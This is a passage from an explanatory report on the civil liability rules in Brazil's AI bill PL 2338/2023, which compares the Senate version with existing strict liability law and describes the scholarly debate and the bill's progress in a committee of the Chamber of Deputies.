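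The pedestrian might well get the same result under this version, because the Civil Code already imposes strict liability for inherently dangerous activities. But the pedestrian's lawyer would have to persuade a judge that running a driverless van is one. The neighbour would no longer start with a presumption in their favour and would have to ask the court to reverse the burden of proof. The Senate's rules fit more easily with existing law and avoid some of the arguments over categories, but courts could treat similar accidents differently until the STJ settled the matter.

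Scholars were still debating the bill's liability regime in 2026, when Mulholland (2026) published a critical analysis of it, *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*. Two members of the commission have defended the bill more broadly. In a July 2025 article, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) rejected the claim that "to regulate is to kill innovation" and said that the aim was to encourage responsible innovation. Pinheiro made his statements at the 2022 meetings before there was a draft, so they do not show whether he supports either version of the bill.

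In the Chamber, the bill went to a special committee, which had reached its 12th meeting, a public hearing, by 10 September 2025 (Câmara dos Deputados, *Comissão Especial destinada a proferir parecer ao Projeto de Lei nº 2338*, 2025). PL 2338/2023 was still a proposal in May 2026, when Mulholland's article was accepted for publication.
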